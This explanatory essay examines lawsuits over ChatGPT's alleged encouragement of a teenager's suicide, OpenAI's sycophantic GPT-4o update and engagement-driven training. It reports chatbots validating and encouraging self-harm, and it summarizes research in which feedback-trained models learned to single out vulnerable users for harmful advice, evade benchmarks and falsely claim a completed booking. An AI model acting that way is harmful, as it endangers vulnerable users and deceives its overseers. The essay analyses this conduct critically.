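# When chatbots encourage self-harm: misalignment or engagement optimization?

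## What happened, and what would "intended" mean?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The version he used ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other families have since brought similar suits. These cases are central to a debate about why a chatbot would encourage a person to end his life. One view is that the model failed to behave as OpenAI wanted, and another is that it did what OpenAI had built it to do, which was to please users and bring them back.

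According to the parents' *Complaint* (2025), Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within a few months. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide from January 2025, and that it also advised him against opening up to his mother, discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in, praised his plans, and offered help with a farewell letter. Their lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, about six times as many as in his own. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that no safeguard ever ended a conversation.

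The parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." The choices they list include a memory that stored personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, heavy flattery and constant invitations to keep talking. OpenAI answered in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Its lawyers counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They also cited messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot and wrote that people around him had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the parents had quoted the chats selectively. The company had also argued that Raine broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT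 "in the very way it was programmed to act."

The two accounts of the transcripts conflict less than they seem to. The parents concede that ChatGPT often suggested getting help, but they complain that it then kept discussing suicide. A reply that did both would raise OpenAI's count of referrals as well as the family's count of mentions. Neither count shows what the replies said, so judging them requires reading whole conversations.

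### Causation and conduct

Whether ChatGPT caused the death depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Raine told the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, in a message quoted in his parents' filing. OpenAI treats this history as evidence that the cause lay elsewhere. But encouragement is most likely to harm people who are already at risk, so the history does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. His growing use of it, which his parents put at an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, is also ambiguous, because it may have deepened his despair or resulted from it.

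Statistics on users in general have the same problem, and scale adds another. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Among that many people, some will die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, or prevents more deaths than it causes. In the same statement, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances, and that request is fair where causation is concerned.

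The Raines allege that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor," the usual standard in California, which does not require plaintiffs to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. But a defendant can ordinarily defeat such a claim by showing that the same harm would have happened anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's suicide, on the ground that the final act was the person's own.

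What the model did is a separate question, and the evidence on it is much better. A counselor who helps a client plan a suicide does wrong whether or not the help causes a death. Chat logs record the model's conduct directly, and testers can measure it without putting anyone at risk. The parents cite the system card (a report on safety tests) for GPT-5, a later model. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5 percent in tests with longer dialogues. A model with the lower score will misbehave in some conversations, whether or not it contributed to any particular death.

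### The lawsuits

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine*, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431 (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for those lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In a separate federal wrongful-death case, Judge Seeborg refused to make the plaintiffs wait for the state proceeding, the Daily Journal reported. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death. Florida sued OpenAI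 in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it advertised a harmful product as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

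Even a verdict for the families might leave open what OpenAI intended. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win without proving that the manufacturer wanted the harm or was careless. The Raines set out California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, and the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Both tests concern the product, so a ladder that collapses under a person of normal weight is defective whatever its maker intended.

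It is uncertain how far courts will apply such rules to conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the plaintiffs as applying familiar doctrines to a new situation. The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case against the maker of another chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward in that case, but left open whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

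Other claims do depend on the company's state of mind. A claim of failure to warn depends on which risks the maker knew of or could have known of. In October 2025 the Raines filed a *First Amended Complaint*, newly alleging that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that, according to their lawyers, this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. To succeed, the Raines will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That would not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to die. Edelson alleges an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement."

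### How training shapes a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The model can then continue almost any text in almost any manner, kind or cruel, because people have written in all these ways. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Typically, the developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they have it produce many responses, give each one a score, called the reward signal, and adjust the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

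People cannot grade millions of responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments. In a common version of the method, reviewers see two responses to the same message, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a number, r(A) and r(B), so that the probability of a reviewer picking A comes out as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

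Reviewers would pick A half the time if the scores were equal, and about 88 percent of the time if A led by two points. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

At this stage, the developer's wishes affect the model only through the score. Scores can come from paid reviewers following written guidelines, automatic checks, or user feedback such as a thumbs-up. If reviewers tend to prefer comforting answers to correct ones, comforting answers score higher and the model shifts toward them, even if everyone at the company would have chosen correctness on reflection.

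Developers also choose among finished versions of a model, often after an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one. Engagement optimization means training a model, or choosing which version to release, so that people use it more or return more often. A company can therefore optimize for engagement without including any measure of it in the reward signal, by releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

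Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. In late April 2025, after Raine's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew, acknowledging that the update was sycophantic. In most conversations the harm is small, such as too much praise for a weak essay. But when a user writes that life is pointless, the same tendency can lead the model to endorse the thought.

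A model is misaligned when what it learned, rather than a lack of ability, makes it behave in ways its developers did not want. If the parents' account is right, the Raine case includes both kinds of failure. OpenAI's moderation software, which is separate from the chatbot, lacked the ability to detect what was in the last photograph their son uploaded, and gave it a self-harm score of zero. But ChatGPT's replies acknowledged what he was planning and carried on, so a failure to detect the danger cannot explain them.

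A model can become misaligned in more than one way. One is a misspecified objective, where the training target rewards something other than what the developer wants, so the model scores well and still does harm. Another is a generalization failure, where the target is sound and penalizes the bad behavior, but the model behaves badly in situations unlike those it met in training. For instance, a model trained mostly on short exchanges might respond safely to one message about suicide but unsafely after several months of such messages.

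### Three senses of "intended"

People who say that a chatbot worked "as designed" can mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence. The same ambiguity arises when a bank pays its tellers for each account they open, and they start opening accounts that no customer asked for. The bank may have wanted the false accounts. It may have chosen only the target, the number of accounts, without expecting false ones. Or it may have known that the scheme would tempt tellers to cheat and kept it anyway.

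The least plausible claim is that OpenAI *wanted* its model to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves. The families don't claim this, and a company that depends on returning customers gains nothing from their deaths. Ostrovsky notes that even after the rule changes the Raines object to, OpenAI still instructed the model not to encourage self-harm.

The claim that OpenAI *chose the target* that produced the conduct concerns training and release. Supporting it would require evidence of what the company rewarded and how it chose between versions, as well as evidence that such a target leads to such replies. The claim could be true even if nobody at the company foresaw the result.

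The claim that OpenAI *knew of the risk and went ahead* is about which warnings and test results it had, and when. It could be true even if engagement played no part in causing the harm. A company might learn that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, without understanding why, and release the model anyway. People in the same company also know different things, so a safety researcher may have seen a danger that the people who set the training target had not.

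Separating these senses of "intended" gives us three readings of the chatbot cases to test. One is that OpenAI wanted a chatbot that would steer suicidal users toward help and trained it to do so, but got something else. Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety researcher, has used the Raine case in roughly this way. If this reading is right, we should find that OpenAI's training penalized encouragement of self-harm and that the bad replies cluster in situations the training covered poorly.

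On the reading closest to Edelson's, the harm was a side effect of the model succeeding at keeping users engaged. On this view, OpenAI wanted people to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to come back, and a chatbot that validates everything and never ends a conversation served that purpose. Supporting this view would require evidence that the validating replies increased use and that people at OpenAI kept them for that reason.

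A target chosen for engagement may also have produced replies that nobody wanted. In that case, OpenAI intended the target but not the replies. The model would be misaligned because its objective was misspecified, and engagement optimization would explain why the objective was wrong. The two popular explanations would then be parts of the same account. Defenders of this reading have to show that OpenAI used such a target and that it can lead a model beyond flattery to encouraging self-harm.

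## What was OpenAI aiming for with GPT-4o in spring 2025?

OpenAI had several conflicting aims for GPT-4o in spring 2025. Its published rules forbade the model to flatter users or encourage self-harm. But in training, OpenAI rewarded responses that users liked, among other things, and when it chose which version to release, it looked at how often people came back. Most of the evidence for this comes from the company's own account of a failed update in April 2025 and from journalists who interviewed its employees.

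### The April update

The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published on May 2, a week after the update reached all users. OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, "in ways that were not intended."

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers typically test many small changes separately, then combine them in a new version. They train that version on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with company rules and liked by users. The weight they give each signal shapes the model's behavior.

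The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

A new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the total reward is

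R = (1 − w)P + wU,

where P is the primary signal, U is user feedback, and w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose too that a candid reply beats a flattering one by 2 points on P and loses to it by 3 points on U. The candid reply earns more in total only if 2(1 − w) is greater than 3w, which means that w must be below 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, although the primary signal still favors candor. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

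OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people in despair. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

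The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt and found in it an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing this line was part of the fix. If the line was real, the model may have flattered users partly because it was following an instruction, which is a simpler failure than learning the wrong thing in training.

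Before the rollback, one expert told Fortune that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. The postmortem supports this, at least for the flattery. It also shows that the company added the reward that probably made the problem worse, and released the model despite its testers' doubts.

### Version HH and the return rate

Employees gave a less flattering account of the same decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former staff, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the investigation, engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on those. A version staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users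 preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among colleagues, he said, and some asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

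The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. One member said it felt off, and the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with the postmortem, in which OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion did not appear in the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than "slightly off" before it released HH.

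The two accounts agree that training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which is what staff concluded when they examined HH after the rollback.

They differ again on the version that replaced HH. OpenAI's postmortem described it as "more balanced." It was a version from late March that employees called GG, and it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI restored it anyway, reportedly to keep its gains in math, science and coding and not because of its effect on usage. The company may not have understood how sycophantic HH was before releasing it, but it could hardly have been unaware of the problem with GG when it restored that version.

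### Training reward or release decision?

Engagement could have influenced GPT-4o through the training reward or through the choice of version to release, and the evidence is different for each.

OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, but it apparently used another kind of user feedback much earlier. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that ziyunli excerpted online, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that engineers trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization." Prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the method seems mainly to have improved the model's appeal to users.

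Both kinds of feedback record whether a user liked a response, but not whether the user came back. A developer could train a model directly on return rates, for example by having a reward model predict which replies lead people to return the next day. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but outsiders can't rule it out, since the company's published list of reward signals ends with "and so on." In its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Return rates would be one crude way to measure that, but OpenAI made the promise after the update and did not mention them.

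The evidence that return rates influenced releases is stronger. Four employees described HH's advantage in bringing people back, and OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests. But choosing between finished versions changes a model's behavior less than training does. If the versions' effects on return rates followed a bell curve, the highest of five would on average be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The company can also select only behavior that training has already produced.

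Over several updates, the reward signal and the choice of releases can reinforce each other. When a training method produces a popular version, engineers have a reason to use the method again. Schechner and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing those signals could make the model unsafe.

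### Which versions came before Raine's death?

Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so neither HH nor the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI introduced with it can explain what ChatGPT told him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | OpenAI publishes its first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
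| January 2025 | ChatGPT begins giving Raine information about methods, according to his parents |
| February 12, 2025 | OpenAI publishes a revised Model Spec |
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI releases version GG |
| April 11, 2025 | Raine dies |
| April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI releases version HH |
| April 28–29, 2025 | OpenAI restores version GG |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |

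GG matters more to the case, but it was available for only the last few weeks of Raine's life. The conduct his parents describe began months earlier, under versions that OpenAI has never explained in comparable detail. If the Journal's report is right, user preferences had helped shape GPT-4o since before its release, but nobody outside the company knows how much they influenced the versions Raine used. The postmortem gives some reason to think those versions were less sycophantic than HH, since the primary reward signal was still limiting sycophancy.

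In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to behavior it had not seen before. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

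### The rules on flattery and self-harm

OpenAI's published rules opposed both sycophancy and encouraging self-harm. Under the "Don't be sycophantic" section of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in February, the model should give constructive criticism and should not change its position just to agree with the user. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as an example of a model's behavior not matching those rules. The Model Spec also has a stricter rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm." Users can override the sycophancy rule by asking for something else, but neither they nor outside developers can override the self-harm rule.

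In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI originally required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, then relaxed this rule in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The dated texts support only part of this account.

The Raines cite as the original rule guidelines from 2022 that call for a refusal when a user requests inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That is narrower than a ban on discussing self-harm, because someone who confides that he feels suicidal is not asking for such content. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond to distress with supportive language. If so, the supportive approach was more than a year older than GPT-4o, though OpenAI made this statement only on the day the Raines sued.

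The alleged loosening of May 2024 refers to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024). The Raines accurately quote its instruction that, in conversations about mental health, the model should let users "feel heard and understood" and should not change or quit the conversation. But OpenAI listed this among the model's defaults, which users could override, and put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm among the fixed rules. The Raines call the two instructions contradictory, but a crisis counselor follows both by staying on the line while refusing to help with a plan. In OpenAI's examples, the model should likewise decline a request for methods but not change the subject when a user admits to suicidal thoughts.

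The Raines' argument is stronger on how hard this is to do reliably. A flat refusal is easy to train and check, but a sympathetic conversation can run for months, and the model has to stay within the limit in every reply. In the same August post, which the Raines quote, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations grow longer.

In February 2025, OpenAI kept its self-harm ban but pressed the model harder to stay in conversations about mental health. The Raines say OpenAI took self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and merely told the model to take extra care. The ban is in a section about taking extra care, but it has its own heading there and the highest level of authority. The Raines also cite an instruction to "try" to prevent harm, which comes from a separate passage on imminent danger. They say the model had to assume innocent intent and ignore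 the evidence that had built up in earlier chats, but OpenAI told it to consider the context of a request, including the user's history where available. OpenAI did add that the model should "never" change or quit a conversation about mental health, along with detailed advice on acknowledging feelings and helping users explore them. The texts do not show whether OpenAI made these changes to increase usage or because it thought that turning distressed people away would hurt them.

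The publication dates also don't show when ChatGPT itself changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, and in February 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version. The Raines call the February text a "reprogramming," after which their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The increase may have had other causes, including the release of GG, and there is no public evidence that he ever used a model trained on the February text.

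### Engagement as a goal

OpenAI denies that it set out to hold people's attention. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But it also said that it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong gave the Times the same explanation. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement."

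A high return rate is poor evidence that users are doing well, because it counts a student who comes back every day for help with chemistry the same as a lonely person who comes back every day because the chatbot has replaced his friends. In fall 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though heavy use could have been either a cause or a result of these problems.

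OpenAI continued to pursue growth in usage after the lawsuits began. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals," according to the Journal reporting summarized in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. These memos show that growth was a priority and that managers saw some tension between growth and the safer model. However, a target for daily users is not a reward signal, and the memos were written at least six months after Raine's death.

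Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger years before. In 2020, the app Replika used OpenAI's language model to power AI companions, and some users wrote on forums that they relied on these companions to manage suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Colleagues disagreed about whether to keep supplying Replika. Some argued that adults should be free to choose, but the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Because Krueger had tested a much older model, this is evidence that people at OpenAI knew of the general danger, but not that they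 knew how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, when about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. The decision angered some of the model's most devoted users, but so few people still used it that OpenAI lost little engagement.

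## Can training on user approval produce encouragement of self-harm?

Training on user approval can make a chatbot encourage self-destructive behavior, even if the chatbot started out safe. Researchers showed this with simulated users in 2024, before OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward signal. It is less certain that real users' ratings have the same effect, or that training on approval played a large part in any particular death, because chatbots can come to encourage self-harm in other ways.

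### How a validating reply can win

Suppose a user writes that he has stopped answering his friends because he thinks they are better off without him. An honest reply would disagree and urge him to call one of them, while a validating reply would tell him his decision makes sense. The scores below are invented, and the totals again combine the primary reward (P) and user approval (U) as (1 − w)P + wU.

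| Reply | P | U | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Validating | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The replies score equally when 0.8 − 0.5w = 0.5 + 0.4w, which gives w = 1/3, and the validating reply scores higher at any weight above that.

Users also differ in what they reward. Suppose that 98 users in 100 rate the validating reply 0.2 and the honest one 0.9, while the other two rate them as in the table. With w at 0.5, a model that is honest with everyone scores 0.844 on average, and a model that validates only those two scores 0.847. The difference is tiny, but training responds to the scores of individual replies, and in those two conversations the validating reply scores 0.15 higher. A model that can tell the two groups apart therefore scores highest by validating the few users who reward it and being honest with everyone else.

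### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and a language model predicted how those users would rate the answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the new version in the next round. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

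In a setting called therapy-talk, simulated users described something harmful they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported the wish. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. It grew more extreme as training went on, sometimes adding advice on how to carry out the act. Harmful behavior also emerged when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

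The researchers then made most of the users harder to exploit. Each user had a short background implying that the person was either independent, or gullible and too reliant on the chatbot. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this from other cues when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

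Standard tests did not detect the change. The model trained with a user population that was 2 percent exploitable scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Even if OpenAI had required a standard sycophancy test before its April update, it might have missed harm confined to a small group of users.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence about the model's aims. But it does show that a model can use caring language in a transcript even if its training rewarded harm.

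Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data, and it made the problem harder to see by improving the model's benchmark scores. The second was to have another model remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This worked better, but the chatbot still picked up harmful habits from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

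The filter also had a side effect in a setting where users asked the chatbot to book a trip and its booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of going, which the filtering model was less likely to recognize as harmful.

Williams and colleagues instructed a model to rate replies as an exploitable person might. Their experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but it assumes that some real users would give them and does not measure how often they do. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce this effect. They did not test this with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

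The setup also differed from OpenAI's in important ways. Simulated approval was the only reward (w = 1 in the example above), whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with other signals. In Therapy-talk, the model gave each user a single reply. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to make the model much more harmful. The harms they describe do not include suicide.

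That last gap may be smaller than it looks, because habits that the models learned on one harmful topic consistently carried over to others, and often to quite different settings. A model rewarded by users who like support in their quarrels and bad decisions might therefore also encourage a suicidal user to self-harm, even if no suicidal user had ever rewarded it for doing so.

OpenAI researchers knew of the experiment. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) cited it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* as evidence that a chatbot may exploit social cues to raise its ratings. Phang and the other lead writers worked at OpenAI, and the paper appeared in April 2025, the month the company released HH.

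### Do real people reward validation?

People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They also gave the models statements about potentially harmful acts, including self-harm. Among the replies that took a clear position, 47 percent endorsed the act.

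The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to side with them, and half to one instructed to oppose them. Those with the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again about 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

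However, the study compared the flattering version with a harsh one. According to an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the opposing version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The scolding may have put some participants off more than the flattery attracted them. The study had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also relied on what participants said about whether they would return and did not check whether anyone did.

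A quarrel with a friend is also very different from a suicidal crisis. Someone who feels hopeless might give the best rating to a reply that argues with him, especially if he wrote hoping to hear a reason to live. The *Science* results make it plausible that user ratings push models toward general agreement, but they don't show whether people in crisis would reward a chatbot for agreeing that they should die.

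OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed people for longer in the month-long trial of GPT-4o mentioned earlier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the participants who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and no group went without a chatbot.

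The researchers did randomly assign participants to type, speak to a neutral voice, or speak to a voice designed to be more emotionally engaging. Those assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at equal levels of use, they reported less dependence and less problematic use than those who typed, though these advantages faded among heavier users. The comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, it counts against the idea that anything that makes a chatbot more engaging must harm its users.

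Average satisfaction may hide harm to a small group of users. Phang and colleagues' companion study of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If some of those users also reward validation unusually often, a model could learn to treat them differently while overall satisfaction still looked good, as happened in the simulation.

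### Chai Research and the death in Belgium

OpenAI denies optimizing for time spent, but Chai Research, a small company in California, has published a method for doing nearly that. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an effort to make conversations longer and bring more users back.

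They started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that was tuned on novels and other literature because tuning on ordinary dialogue had made the model bland. They then trained a small reward model on millions of conversations from the app. It learned to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply, whether the user would ask the chatbot to try again, or both. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest.

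The company tested the method on groups of at least 10,000 new users over 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are proportional, so if 10 percent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best method would have raised that to about 13 percent. In other tests with more training data, conversations grew by about 51 percent. The maximum gain reported in the paper's summary is 70 percent, but the largest in its detailed results is 54 percent, part of which came from switching to a differently tuned chatbot.

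The measures of success were conversation length, requests for another reply, star ratings and return rates, none of which measured harm. When the reward model was trained on whether people kept talking, the last replies before a user left counted as failures. A reply that persuaded someone to close the app and phone a friend would therefore have counted as a failure.

Chai's method left the chatbot's weights unchanged, so, like OpenAI's choice between finished versions, it could only favor behavior the model already produced. It also relied mainly on what users did, whereas the reward OpenAI is known to have used relied on what users said they liked. When Irvine and colleagues tried star ratings instead, conversations lengthened by less than 10 percent.

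In March 2023, the month the paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app for six weeks. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), he had become isolated and deeply anxious about the climate, and he confided in a character named Eliza. His widow supplied the chats and said Eliza had encouraged him to kill himself. Thomas Rialan, a Chai co-founder who also worked on the engagement paper, told Vice that the firm was responsible for "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging."

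While writing up their experiment, Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful had happened on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback. They thought the published screenshots of Chai's chatbot resembled the output of their own trained models, and that engagement training working against safety training could have produced its replies.

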